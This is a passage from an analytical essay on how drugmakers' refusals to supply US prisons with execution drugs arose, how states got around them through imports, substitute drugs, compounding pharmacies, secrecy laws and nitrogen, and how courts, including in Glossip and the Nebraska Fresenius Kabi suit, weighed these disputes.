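In 2015 Pfizer bought Hospira, and with it several drugs that prisons could use in executions. On 13 May 2016 Pfizer announced that it would sell seven products only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, on condition that they did not resell them to prisons for lethal injections (Pfizer 2016). Government buyers had to certify that they would use the products only for patients' medical care, and Pfizer promised to monitor distribution and act on violations. Public hospitals could therefore still buy the drugs, but the system relied on officials to certify truthfully.

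*Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016) reports that, with Pfizer's announcement, all 25 manufacturers with federal approval to make potential execution drugs had declared their opposition to the drugs' use in executions. But Hospira had already prohibited this use of its drugs before Pfizer took it over, and WHYY's *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* predicted that the announcement would have little immediate impact.

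Pfizer, an American company, said that it made its products to "enhance and save the lives of the patients we serve". It also had financial reasons to act. New York State's pension fund had been warning drug companies that supplying drugs for executions could damage their reputations and expose them to legal and financial harm if an execution went wrong. Reprieve (2016) said that Pfizer's investors, including the fund, had influenced its decision. Berger (2020), in *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate*, describes how a financial firm had already withdrawn a $70 million investment from another drugmaker, Mylan, because Mylan could not guarantee that prisons would not use its products. The firm said that it would have problems with its own clients if they found out about the shares.

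Reprieve had worked for years to bring companies to this point. It advised manufacturers on distribution controls, briefed investors, and published companies' statements so that others could see what their competitors had done. Its director, Maya Foa, said she had worked with almost every global pharmaceutical company on the issue. Reprieve's involvement in the British case, the European rule and the companies' policies suggests that its influence was considerable, though it has an interest in claiming credit.

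### Corporate choice or foreign policy?

Gibson and Lain (2015), in *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace*, argue that European governments were mainly responsible for the shortage, which many people attributed to companies that did not want to kill anyone. Those governments had tried for decades to end American executions through international law, without success, and then found that restricting the supply of drugs was more effective. In a passage that Berger quotes, Gibson and Lain call the governments "the true instigators" and the companies their agents.

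They point to Italy's demands on Hospira, the British controls, the European rule that followed, and Germany's refusal to release a shipment of thiopental even after a personal plea from the US Secretary of Commerce. They also expect these restrictions to affect American constitutional law. The Supreme Court judges punishments by "evolving standards of decency", and often looks at what states do to see how those standards have changed. If states stop executing people because they cannot get the drugs, a foreign norm could influence how American judges read the Constitution.

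Berger accepts that European governments mattered but thinks Gibson and Lain attribute something with many causes to just one. Drug companies disliked being involved in executions because their business was healing people, and they worried about their image. Abbott told state prison services in 2001 not to use its products in executions, long before European governments got involved. Kayem, an Indian firm, stopped selling thiopental to American prisons in April 2011 and cited the ethos of Hinduism, according to Global Issues' *U.S.: Lethal Injection Treads Murky Ethical Waters*.

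The early objections don't refute Gibson and Lain's argument, though. Abbott and Hospira both told states that they disapproved, but prisons kept getting thiopental. A letter of protest cost a company almost nothing, while tracking every vial would have taken money and effort. Hospira stopped selling thiopental only when the Italian government held it responsible for where the drug went.

Gibson and Lain's account fits Lundbeck less well. They write that companies like Lundbeck "grew a moral backbone only after European governments" had made clear what they expected. But Olsen and Bluestein, in *Danes restrict US use of death penalty drug*, note that Lundbeck made its pentobarbital in Kansas, where European export controls did not apply. The company also restricted sales more than five months before the EU adopted its rule. Scientific American's *Bid to Use Common Anesthetic for Executions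 Threatens U.S. Patients* attributes the decision to Danish and EU human rights laws, but Lundbeck's press release mentions no legal requirement. The release does say that the company had consulted government officials, outside experts and human rights advocates, so officials may have applied some informal pressure.

The relative influence of corporate choice and foreign policy therefore varied by drug. Thiopental disappeared because of a manufacturing failure followed by action from the Italian and British governments. Fresenius Kabi chose to keep propofol from prisons to avoid a European restriction that would have threatened its American business. Lundbeck restricted pentobarbital largely by its own choice, under pressure from campaigners and the press. By 2016 Pfizer was responding to investors and concerns about its reputation, without a foreign government compelling it.

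Without Italy's demands, Hospira would probably have resumed making thiopental, and prisons would have kept buying it through wholesalers despite the company's letters. Few states would have had a reason to try pentobarbital or propofol, and the makers of those drugs might never have had to decide how to respond to their use in executions. Foreign governments turned a temporary shortage into a lasting one, and the companies' own decisions then cut prisons off from most of the alternatives.

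## How prisons got around the refusals, 2010 to 2026

The first states to run out of thiopental looked abroad. Several bought it there even though federal law bars imports of drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, has not approved, and the FDA had approved no foreign thiopental. Arizona's supplier was Dream Pharma, a London company that Lain, in *Lethal Injection Then and Now*, describes as two desks and a filing cabinet in the back of a driving school.

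### Foreign sellers and the duty to stop them

The FDA let the early shipments in. It regarded executions as a matter for law enforcement and believed it could choose which imports to stop. In 2011 prisoners on death row in Arizona, California and Tennessee sued, and in *Cook v. FDA* (2013) a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the agency. The Supreme Court had held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges could not review the FDA's decision to take no action against execution drugs. The appeals court found that the import law was different because it says the FDA "shall" refuse entry to a drug that appears to be unapproved, which left the agency no choice. The court let the states keep the thiopental they already had.

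Some states kept ordering drugs from India. In 2015, Berger recounts, Nebraska sent $54,400 to a salesman near Kolkata who had no background in pharmaceuticals, and it never received the drugs. The same year Arizona paid $27,000 for 1,000 vials of thiopental from India, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Records Show Tennessee Officials Have Spent Nearly $600,000 of Taxpayer Funds*. Federal officials stopped that shipment and one bound for Texas at the border. In 2019 the Justice Department advised that the FDA had no authority over drugs meant for lawful executions, but its advice could not lift a court order.

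### Substitute drugs and the Lockett execution

Prisons could also replace thiopental with another drug. Many used pentobarbital until Lundbeck restricted it and their stocks ran down. In October 2013 Florida turned to midazolam, a sedative used to calm patients before procedures. Hospitals used it widely and several companies made it, so prisons could still find some. But midazolam does not relieve pain, and above a certain dose, giving more has little effect. Critics doubted that it could keep a prisoner unconscious while the paralytic and the potassium chloride took effect. The Supreme Court allowed its use by five votes to four in *Glossip v. Gross* (2015). In August 2018 Nebraska executed Carey Dean Moore with four drugs, including the opioid fentanyl, after a drugmaker's lawsuit failed to stop the execution.

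The case most often blamed on substitution is that of Clayton Lockett, whom Oklahoma executed for murder on 29 April 2014. The state could not get thiopental or pentobarbital, so it used midazolam for the first time. Staff tried veins in several parts of his body before a doctor placed a line in his groin, which they then covered with a sheet. Ten minutes after the midazolam was injected, the doctor declared him unconscious. During the later injections, he groaned, spoke and tried to raise himself. Officials lowered the blinds and called off the execution, but he died 43 minutes after it began.

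Governor Mary Fallin ordered the state's Department of Public Safety to investigate. That September it reported that the failure of the intravenous line had contributed most to what went wrong. The line had stopped delivering the drugs properly into the vein, and nobody noticed because the sheet hid the swelling. The report added that this failure made it hard to judge how well the drugs had worked. The investigators worked for the same state government, so their findings call for some caution, but an independent autopsy for Lockett's lawyers also pointed to the line.

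Lockett's death is therefore weak evidence against midazolam. The execution of Joseph Wood in Arizona that July is better evidence. His IV lines appear to have been working, yet he gasped for most of nearly two hours while staff gave him 15 doses of midazolam and an opioid. Ohio also botched an execution with a new drug combination that year. Berger notes that all three states then stopped executions, and that by 2020 only Ohio had resumed them, for a time. Before stopping, Oklahoma executed one more man, in January 2015, and injected him with the wrong drug.

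### Compounding pharmacies and false pretences

In December 2013, seven weeks after it had planned to use propofol, Missouri executed Allen Nicklasson with pentobarbital from a compounding pharmacy. Such made-to-order drugs fall outside manufacturers' distribution controls and many of the FDA's checks on safety and effectiveness. The workaround let Missouri carry out ten executions in 2014, as many as Texas.

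These workarounds gave less assurance about what was in the syringe. Inspectors found 1,892 regulatory violations at an Oklahoma pharmacy that had supplied Missouri, according to Lain. Berger reports that several Texas prisoners called out that they felt burning as compounded pentobarbital entered their veins. Tennessee's rules required tests of its drugs, but an independent review found that officials had failed to get them properly tested before any of the seven executions since 2018. Two senior prison officials lost their jobs, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *Tennessee Officials Fired After Report Reveals Execution Errors* (2023).

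Other officials misled sellers. In an email that Lain quotes, an Ohio prison official told colleagues to say they were calling from the "Department of Mental Health" and not to mention corrections. By her count, about half a dozen states have bought drugs from companies that refuse to sell them for executions.

The drugs that prisons could still buy were expensive. In 2020 Arizona spent $1.5 million on 1,000 vials of pentobarbital, which arrived in unmarked jars and boxes. It paid $1,500 a vial, compared with $27 a vial for the thiopental it had bought from the Indian seller five years earlier. Utah paid about $200,000 for two doses in 2024 and used both in one execution, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *New document shows Indiana paid $900,000 for execution drug*.

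Governor Mike Braun confirmed that Indiana paid $1.175 million for four doses of execution drugs and that two of them, worth $600,000, expired unused, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Braun clarifies Indiana acquisition of execution drugs; reveals more than $1M spent*. The state later spent another $100,000, according to Indiana Capital Chronicle's *New records show additional Indiana dollars paid for last round of execution* (2026). Tennessee has spent nearly $1.2 million since January 2023, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Newly Obtained Records Reveal Tennessee Spent $1.2 Million for Lethal Injection Drugs* (2026). These sums are small compared with the cost of a capital trial and its appeals, so they are unlikely by themselves to deter a state committed to carrying out executions.

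Short shelf lives also put pressure on states to carry out executions quickly. In 2017 Arkansas scheduled an unprecedented run of executions over eleven days because its drugs were about to expire.

### Laws that hide the supplier

Campaigners could put pressure on a pharmacy only if they knew its name, so many states made the name secret. Their laws typically exempt a supplier's identity from public records requests, and some punish people who reveal it. In Arkansas, recklessly disclosing the identity of a company whose drugs the state uses in executions is a felony that carries up to six years in prison. Supporters say suppliers need protection from harassment and boycotts. Several of these laws also followed embarrassing revelations. Lain points out that Georgia acted just after the press identified Dream Pharma as its source. Idaho acted after it emerged that prison officials had chartered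 a plane and paid $15,000 in cash for drugs in another state.

Secrecy helped South Carolina obtain execution drugs. The state had executed nobody since 2011 and said it could not find anyone willing to sell it the drugs. In May 2023, legislators passed a law protecting suppliers' identities. By September the prison service had pentobarbital, and a year later the state executed Freddie Owens. Evidently, someone could have supplied the drug all along but was afraid of publicity.

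Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking a drug's quality. In November 2026 Indiana executed Jeffrey Weisheit although his lawyers and a group of state legislators had asked for a delay because of concerns about the supplier, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers* (2026). Some recent measures go well beyond protecting sellers. *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a Kentucky law that lets execution procedures bypass the usual rules for making regulations, and an Idaho law that shields them from one of the main forms of judicial review.

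Not all of this secrecy is a response to drugmakers. Missouri passed its secrecy law in 2007, before the shortages. Journalists had revealed that the state's chief executioner was a doctor whom patients had sued for malpractice more than twenty times.

### Nitrogen, the firing squad and the electric chair

Some states tried to stop depending on drugs. On 25 January 2024 Alabama became the first to execute someone with nitrogen, a prisoner named Kenneth Smith. In this method, a mask replaces the prisoner's air with nearly pure nitrogen, and the prisoner dies from lack of oxygen. Alabama had tried to execute Smith by injection in 2022, but staff could not set up an intravenous line. The state's lawyers had predicted that nitrogen would make him unconscious within seconds, but witnesses saw him shake and heave for several minutes.

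Like drugmakers before them, three of the largest American gas suppliers, Airgas, Air Products and Matheson, had barred the use of their nitrogen in executions by March 2024. Their refusals had no visible effect. Alabama executed six more people with nitrogen by the end of 2025, and Louisiana executed one. Nitrogen makes up almost four-fifths of the air, and businesses from welders to food packers buy it in cylinders. The loss of thiopental mattered far more because the drug had only one American maker.

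A federal court blocked Alabama from using nitrogen in an execution, which gas companies had been unable to do. Anthony Boyd's execution in October 2025 lasted nearly 40 minutes, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025). In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the state's nitrogen procedure was cruel and unusual and barred Alabama from using it on Jeffery Lee. The Supreme Court left the order in place over three dissents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alabama Fails in Supreme Court's Newest Emergency Docket Test* (2026). Alabama's attorney general called this a "miscarriage of justice" for Lee's two victims, in a statement from the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026).

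Prisoners who challenge an execution method must identify a feasible alternative, and the judge accepted the firing squad as one. Alabama chose lethal injection instead and executed Lee in September, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *Alabama Executes Jeffery Lee Despite Jury Vote for Life*.

Older methods have returned elsewhere. South Carolina executed three prisoners by firing squad in 2025. Idaho made the firing squad its primary method on 1 July 2026, after spending almost $1 million on a new execution chamber. In Tennessee, where some prisoners may choose how they die, five of the seven men executed between 2018 and 2020 chose the electric chair over an injection that began with midazolam.

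Many states still preferred pentobarbital in late 2026, though Florida used a three-drug injection. On 30 September, Tennessee gave Christa Pike two doses of pentobarbital, and she became the first person in the modern era to survive an execution after receiving the drugs (Jeyaretnam, *Tennessee Reviews Lethal Injection Process After Botched Execution*, 2026). Governor Bill Lee ordered an outside review and said the state would not carry out its other scheduled execution this year (Associated Press, *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny*, 2026).

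The federal government used pentobarbital for 13 executions in 2020 and 2021, then stopped. In April 2026 the Justice Department called for a return to the drug and also proposed the firing squad, electrocution and gas.

### Why executions fell, then rose

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
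| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 | 2026 | 39 (to 20 November) |

*America is seeing an uptick in executions* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the 2025 total was the highest since 2009. The 2026 figure is calculated from the count of 153 executions since the start of 2022 in *Map of States With Most Executions as Death Row Pastor Depicts TX* (Miller and Mesa, 2026), which comes from the Death Penalty Information Center's database.

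No study appears to have isolated the effect of the drug shortages on the fall in executions between 2009 and 2016. During the same period, juries were imposing fewer death sentences, public support for the death penalty was falling and some states were abolishing it. Executions had already dropped from 98 in 1999 to 52 in 2009, when prisons could still buy thiopental. The 2009 figure was somewhat high because states were catching up after a pause while the Supreme Court considered lethal injection. The pandemic also contributed to the low figures for 2020 and 2021.

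Berger nonetheless thinks that problems with lethal injection were a significant cause. He cites another law professor, Brandon Garrett, who counted at least eleven states where these problems had put executions on hold. Courts were letting states do more or less what they wanted, but doctors, drug companies, investors and regulators kept making executions harder to carry out, mostly for their own reasons and without coordinating. Berger calls the result a stalemate in which supporters of the death penalty could not revive it and opponents could not end it.

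He also gives a reason to discount what states said about the shortages. Texas executed about ten people a year between 2015 and 2019, so it was possible to get the drugs. In states where support for executions was lukewarm, a governor could blame the shortage and avoid both carrying out executions and openly opposing them. The refusals probably mattered most in those states, because they made executions take more effort than officials were willing to make.

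The figures since 2024 fit this explanation. Florida carried out 19 of the 47 executions in 2025, and ten other states carried out the rest, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Report Examines Florida's Unprecedented Execution Pace and Trends in 2025*. Florida's governor, who alone decides when to sign death warrants, wanted many more executions, and by 19 November 2026 the state had executed another 20 people. No drugmaker is known to have relaxed its policy in those years, but officials who wanted executions had found ways to get drugs.

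### Did the refusals make executions worse?

Lain argues that problems with lethal injection have helped the movement to abolish the death penalty. Legislators adopted the method partly because it made killing look like sleep, which let people support executions without thinking much about them. Botched executions and improvised drug purchases have since put the subject back in the news, given the public reasons to distrust the officials in charge, and brought drug companies, doctors and the press into conflict with the states. Most of the movement's new allies do not oppose the death penalty itself. Drug companies, for example, object to the use of their products, and news organisations to secrecy.

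Her claim that lethal injection has "brought the death penalty to its knees" looks too strong after 47 executions in 2025. But public opinion has moved in the direction she describes. Miller and Mesa report that a Gallup poll taken after Pike's failed execution found 49 per cent support for the death penalty, down from 52 per cent a year earlier and the lowest since 1971. The number of people on death row has fallen below 2,000 for the first time since the 1980s. Wrongful convictions and other concerns have also contributed to these long declines, so the drugmakers' refusals can explain only part of them.

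On the less favourable reading, the refusals led states to replace a fairly reliable anaesthetic with worse drugs from worse sources, and to hide what they were doing. The evidence on secrecy is strong, since laws protecting suppliers' names make sense only if suppliers have reason to fear exposure, and South Carolina's law worked because it removed that fear.

The evidence on pain is more mixed. Midazolam was probably a worse choice than thiopental, and Wood's death suggests how much worse. But if Lain is right that lethal injection was torturous from the start, the older executions were not humane either. States that now use pentobarbital alone have also stopped using the paralytic, which may have hidden distress that witnesses can now see.

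Many of the worst recent failures also had little to do with which drug the state had bought. Idaho called off Thomas Creech's execution in 2024, and Tennessee called off Tony Carruthers's in May 2026, because staff could not set up an intravenous line. Pike's lawyers say that the pentobarbital probably pooled in her arms instead of entering her bloodstream, which would resemble what happened to Lockett. In Texas that November, staff struggled to find a vein in 70-year-old Reinaldo Dennes, whose spiritual adviser described him thrashing and begging to die. A reliable supply of thiopental would not have prevented any of this. Skilled medical staff might have, but most doctors refuse to take part in executions, and their refusal has probably contributed as much as the drugmakers' to failed executions.

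### Who is responsible for the harm

At the Supreme Court's hearing in *Glossip*, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether judges should tolerate "what amounts to a guerilla war against the death penalty". He suggested that opponents had made it impossible for states to get drugs that would kill with little or no pain. On this view, the people who took away the better drug share the blame for the suffering its substitute causes, because they could foresee that states would look for one. A manufacturer's clear conscience does not help a prisoner who suffers because of midazolam.

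Suppose the company refuses to sell its bait to the lakeside town that wanted to cull its geese, and the council puts out a slower poison instead. The company could have predicted this, and the geese are worse off than if it had sold the bait. But the council chose the poison and could have left the geese alone. If a supplier had to help whenever the buyer would otherwise do something crueller, any buyer could get its help by threatening to do something crueller.

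States had the same choice. Ohio paused executions in 2019 over concerns that its method caused severe suffering, and Missouri had given up propofol when hospitals were at risk. A state holds the prisoner, selects the drug, hires the staff and has a constitutional duty to avoid cruelty. It is therefore mainly responsible for harm caused by its workarounds, and wholly responsible where the harm comes from skipped tests or a badly placed needle. Secrecy makes its position worse, because hiding the supplier makes it harder for anyone else to discover a bad drug in time.

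The refusers still bear some responsibility, and how much depends on what they were trying to do. Lundbeck did not want to take part in executions, and it could reasonably say that what Oklahoma did next was Oklahoma's decision. Campaigners who organised refusals to stop executions are responsible for the foreseeable harms of that strategy as well as its successes. If the strategy spared some prisoners by delaying their executions but left others to die more painfully, its defenders have to argue that the benefit to the first group justified the harm to the second. Without a reliable estimate of how many executions the shortages prevented, neither they nor their critics can settle that argument with numbers.

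## Drugmakers in court and the appeal to the voters' will, 2015 to 2018

Prisoners went to court to challenge the substitute drugs that states had adopted for executions, and drugmakers sued to stop states from using drugs that the companies said officials had obtained improperly. In both kinds of case, the states' defenders argued that the public had chosen the death penalty and that its opponents were undoing that choice by cutting off the supply of drugs.

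### How *Glossip* explained the shortage

In *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on whether Oklahoma could use midazolam in executions. Writing for the majority, Justice Samuel Alito started from the premise that, because the death penalty is constitutional, there must be a constitutional way to carry it out. He then blamed the drug shortage on activists. He wrote that they had pressed companies not to supply drugs for executions, that the only American maker of thiopental "was persuaded to cease production", and that the Danish maker of pentobarbital had blocked shipments to prisons after similar lobbying.

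The activists did all this, but the opinion leaves out a good deal. It mentions that Hospira suspended production in 2009, but not that the company had lost its supply of the active ingredient or that it feared liability in Italy. It also says little about the companies' own reasons, noting only that the Danish firm opposed the death penalty.

The shortage mattered because a prisoner who challenges an execution method must identify an available alternative that carries substantially less risk of pain. The prisoners proposed thiopental or pentobarbital, but the trial court had found that Oklahoma could get neither, so they lost on this point because others had refused to sell the drugs. The majority also ruled, as a separate ground, that the prisoners had not shown midazolam to be ineffective.

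At the U.S. Supreme Court's hearing in *Glossip* two months earlier, Alito had made his remark about a "guerilla war" against the death penalty and said that opponents were free to persuade legislatures to abolish it or to ask the Court to strike it down. Justice Antonin Scalia said that he would be more inclined to find midazolam intolerable if a perfectly safe drug were available, but that abolitionists had made sure none was. Justice Anthony Kennedy pressed the prisoners' lawyer, Robin Konrad, to say whether the cause of the shortage was relevant, and she said it was not.

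Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with Konrad in her dissent. She wrote that the prisoners had not helped create the shortage and that it was odd to punish them for the companies' actions, which were "of course, wholly lawful". Because nothing forces a state to execute anyone, she argued, a state with only cruel methods available must not carry out executions. She also noted that Texas and Missouri were still using pentobarbital, which suggests that abolitionists' efforts do not fully explain Oklahoma's difficulty in getting it.

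Dorf (2015), in *Justices Alito and Scalia Liken Death Penalty Opponents to Terrorists*, considered whether the two justices could rely on the rule that people may not profit from their own wrongs. A New York court applied that rule in 1889 when it refused to let a murderer inherit from the grandfather he had killed. But the Oklahoma prisoners had not caused the drug shortage, and the campaigners were not their agents. Holding the shortage against the prisoners would be like disinheriting the murderer's whole family. Dorf thought the justices' reasoning was closer to a policy of never paying ransom, which lets some hostages suffer to deter people from taking more.

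The justices had reason to worry about incentives. If the Court had barred midazolam because better drugs existed that nobody would sell, each new refusal would have brought states closer to having no lawful method of execution. But the majority's ruling put the burden on prisoners, who had no control over the refusals and whom the Constitution protects from cruel punishment whatever a drug company does.

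Scheidegger (2015), in *A major setback for the antidemocratic war of attrition*, welcomed the ruling. He was a lawyer at the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief supporting Oklahoma. He argued that opponents had failed to convince the public, so they made the death penalty slow and expensive and then cited the delay and expense as reasons to abolish it. He compared this to smashing someone's windshield and then offering to buy the car cheaply because it needs work.

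That comparison assumes that the opponents did something wrong. Declining to sell a drug is legal, unlike smashing a windshield, and many of the companies that declined were not trying to end executions. Scheidegger is more persuasive about the campaigners' shifting objections. In 1992 lawyers for a California prisoner argued against the gas chamber by citing lethal injection as the better method. States that still lacked lethal injection then adopted it, and opponents of the death penalty later attacked that method too.

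Scalia made the most direct appeal to the voters' will in a separate opinion, writing that "the People" had repeatedly voted for the death penalty and that the framers of the Constitution had left the question to them. He was responding to Justice Stephen Breyer's suggestion that the Court might abolish the punishment, not to the drug companies. A court that strikes down the death penalty takes it out of voters' hands, whereas a company that refuses to sell a drug leaves the law in force. To use Scalia's argument against a company, a state would have to show that the refusal had much the same effect as striking down the law.

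### The suits in Arkansas and Nevada

A wholesaler's promise not to resell to prisons normally binds only the wholesaler, so a manufacturer that wanted to recover its drugs from a state could not rely on that promise alone. The manufacturer had to show that the state itself had done something wrong, such as deceiving the seller or knowingly getting it to break its contract.

McKesson Medical-Surgical, a distributor, sued Arkansas in April 2017, two days before the state hoped to carry out its first executions since 2005. Courthouse News reported that McKesson accused the prison service of illegally obtaining ten boxes of vecuronium bromide, the paralytic in the state's three-drug injection, and said that using them would damage the company's reputation. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Arkansas executions* quotes the complaint as alleging that officials led McKesson to believe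 the order was for a physician and for "a legitimate medical purpose".

Witnesses disagreed about whether officials had been open about why they were buying the drug. According to FindLaw, McKesson's salesman testified that the official he dealt with never told him it was for lethal injections. Only the salesman had kept their text messages.

Some of the state's arguments did not depend on who was telling the truth. The attorney general, Leslie Rutledge, argued that barring the drug "amounts to a stay of executions" and that the trial court had no power to grant one, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Another state lawyer said that McKesson had "made a mistake but cannot unwind the transaction", according to the Press Herald. That would be a good answer if McKesson had been careless about its customer, but not if officials had caused the mistake by misleading the salesman.

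On 19 April Judge Alice Gray barred the state from using the drug. Officials said they could not get it anywhere else, so her order held up all the remaining executions (Whites-Koditschek, 2017, *Pulaski County Judge Effectively Blocks All Executions*). The Arkansas Supreme Court then set the order aside, and the state used the drug in four executions that month (KUAR, 2017). The suit continued until April 2018, when the court dismissed it at both sides' request because the drug had expired (Womack, 2018, concurring in *State of Arkansas v. McKesson Medical-Surgical, Inc*). No court gave a final ruling on whether Arkansas had deceived McKesson.

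Alvogen, a maker of midazolam, had more success in Nevada, where it sued in July 2018 over the planned execution of Scott Dozier. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Drugmaker sues Nebraska as 15 death penalty states oppose ruling blocking use* (2018) reports Alvogen's allegations that officials had defrauded its distributor by concealing what the drug was for, and had it shipped to a state office several hundred miles from the prison. The company argued that officials had implied they had a medical reason to want the drug by ordering a medicine. A state trial court barred Nevada from using Alvogen's midazolam and stayed the execution. Hikma, a maker of fentanyl, joined the suit to keep its own drug out of Nevada's executions.

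In August, fifteen other states, all with Republican attorneys general, urged the Nevada Supreme Court to lift the order. Echoing Alito, they called the suit in their brief the "latest front in the guerilla warfare" by activists and defence lawyers. The Death Penalty Information Center points out that they offered no facts to support this. The states also claimed that the Arkansas Supreme Court had rejected the same arguments, but that court had sent McKesson's case back for more evidence.

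The brief does not answer Alvogen's main complaint, which is that Nevada obtained the drug by fraud. A seller can object to fraud whatever it thinks of executions, and a state's power to punish murder does not include a power to deceive sellers. If Nevada bought the drug honestly, it could defend itself by proving that.

### Nebraska's referendum and the Fresenius Kabi suit

Nebraska was a better test of the argument from the voters' will, because its voters had recently voted on the death penalty themselves, giving it clearer democratic authorisation than most policies have. In 2015 the legislature abolished the death penalty over Governor Pete Ricketts's veto. In 2016 about 61 per cent of voters chose to restore it, according to DW's *Execution can go ahead despite drugmaker's opposition* (2018).

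The following year the state adopted a new sequence of four drugs: the sedative diazepam, the opioid fentanyl, the paralytic cisatracurium and potassium chloride. It planned to use them first on Carey Dean Moore, who had murdered two Omaha taxi drivers in 1979 and had stopped fighting his execution. Officials would not say where they had bought the drugs.

Fresenius Kabi, whose propofol Missouri had planned to use in 2013, suspected that it had made two of Nebraska's execution drugs. The state's potassium chloride came in 30-millilitre vials, and the company said that nobody else sold it in that size. In 2015 one of its distributors had mistakenly sold potassium chloride to the Nebraska prison service, and a lawyer there had assured the company that it was only for treating sick prisoners. On 24 July 2018 Fresenius Kabi wrote to Ricketts and offered a refund if the state returned the drugs,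 Courthouse News reported. It got no reply and sued on 7 August, a week before the execution.

Fresenius Kabi claimed that the state could have obtained the drugs only in breach of the company's distribution contracts, and that the state had wrongfully interfered with the company's business relationships. It asked the court to order the drugs returned through replevin, an old legal remedy for recovering goods that someone else wrongly holds. It also made constitutional claims based on interstate commerce and due process. The company said the execution would harm its reputation with investors and business partners and bring closer scrutiny from American and European regulators.

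Scott Frakes, the head of the prison service, swore in reply that the drugs came from a licensed American pharmacy. According to Simple Justice's *Nebraska to use fentanyl for execution* (2018), he also swore that his department had not obtained them by deceit or done anything to get around the company's distribution controls. Kelly (2018) reported in *Federal lethal injection lawsuit becomes a showdown over future Nebraska executions* that the state did not deny that Fresenius Kabi had made the drugs. Frakes said he had approached at least 40 suppliers in six states. Only one had agreed to sell, and it would not sell again. The potassium chloride would expire on 31 August.

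Federal judge Richard Kopf heard the case on 10 August and refused to stop the execution. In deciding whether to grant this kind of emergency order, he had to weigh four factors: whether the company faced irreparable harm, how that harm compared with the harm to the state, whether the company was likely to win at trial, and the public interest. He found that all four favoured Nebraska.

Kopf called the company's alleged injury "far too speculative", according to MPR News' *Nebraska carries out 1st execution using fentanyl* (2018). The company could not prove that the drugs were its own. The state's lawyers added that only the lawsuit had publicly linked the company to the drugs. Kopf also said the company would have a "rough row to hoe" to win unless Frakes was lying, Courthouse News reported.

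Nebraska's secrecy therefore helped the state win. The company's lawyer, Mark Christensen, told the judge that the state could end the case just by saying the drugs were someone else's. The state said nothing, and the company lost partly because it could not show whose drugs they were. Kopf's reasoning still makes some sense, since a company's reputation is unlikely to suffer from something nobody knows. But a company that objects to helping kill someone is involved in the killing whether or not the public finds out. Fresenius Kabi did not rest its case on that objection. Because the legal test depended on how the applicant would be injured, the company had good reason to talk about its business instead.

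Kopf then weighed that business interest against the referendum. In his order, which Simple Justice quotes at length, he wrote that legislators had "decided to kill the death penalty" and the people had then "decided to resurrect it". He considered the public interest far broader than "corporate self-interest" and said it had "everything to do with the functioning of a democracy". Since Moore had waited decades, he wrote, any further delay would be "tantamount to nullifying Nebraska law" (UPI, 2018).

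Fresenius Kabi appealed, complaining that Kopf had mistaken a concern about its business for "a calculated, abolitionist ploy". Three days after his ruling, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed it in *Fresenius Kabi USA, LLC v. State of Nebraska* (2018). The court accepted that the company took no stand on capital punishment, but held that the speculative nature of the injury was enough on its own to defeat the request. It also found that Kopf could consider Nebraska's plans because the test requires judges to consider the public interest, but it did not hold that a popular vote overrides a supplier's terms of sale.

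Fresenius Kabi decided not to go to the Supreme Court, according to Courthouse News, and Nebraska executed Moore on 14 August. The company had no record of selling either drug to the prison service, directly or through authorised distributors. After the execution, a spokesman said the company still did not know for certain whether the state had used its products (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Nebraska obtained lethal injection from unauthorised source, says Fresenius Group*, 2018).

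The evidence probably explains much of why courts in Nebraska and Nevada ruled differently. In Nevada, Alvogen could describe a particular sale by its own distributor, while in Nebraska, Fresenius Kabi had to infer a sale from the size of a vial. Nevada's law, like Nebraska's, provided for the death penalty, but a court there still blocked the drug's use.

### What Nebraska's voters had decided

The referendum clearly authorised the death penalty. Kopf had to consider the public interest, so he was right to give weight to a recent statewide vote on the punishment at issue.

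The state adopted the four-drug method the year after the vote, so voters cannot have approved it. That alone is a weak objection, because people who vote for a policy usually expect officials to work out the details. A vote to restore executions would mean little if every change of drug needed another referendum.

The vote is much harder to read as permission to use a company's goods against its terms. Suppose the lakeside town's residents had voted for the goose cull themselves, and the council then bought the bait from a wholesaler that had promised the manufacturer not to sell it for culls. The vote would show that the town wanted the cull, but a court could not determine from it whether the council had tricked the wholesaler or who was entitled to the bait.

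Kopf's appeal to democracy therefore depended on how Nebraska got the drugs, a question he had not finally decided. Property and contract laws are public decisions too, so if the state had obtained the drugs wrongfully, ordering their return would have enforced the law rather than nullifying it. The company would have lost even without the referendum if the state had obtained them properly.

The vote mattered most while the facts were still uncertain. Kopf had to decide who should bear the risk of a mistake. He could reasonably worry that the drugs would expire before a trial, and the company would then get everything it wanted without proving its case. But the execution would also settle the matter for good, because the state could not return drugs it had already injected. When either side might suffer a permanent loss, the strength of the company's legal claim deserves close attention.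 Kopf dealt with it only briefly, which the Eighth Circuit excused because of the tight deadline and the company's weak case on the other three points.

Kopf's claim about nullifying the law was also too strong, because a delay would have left the death penalty in force and Moore under sentence, as he had been since 1980. The company was responsible for very little of that wait. Kopf also relied on Moore's wish to die, but one prisoner's choice does not show what the public had authorised.

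### If every supplier refuses

Nebraska had a better argument, which was that it could not replace the drugs. Frakes described his search and warned that if the court took the drugs away, the state's death sentence would become a "de facto" life sentence. The fourteen states that supported Nebraska similarly described a nationwide campaign to deny states the drugs they needed for lawful executions.

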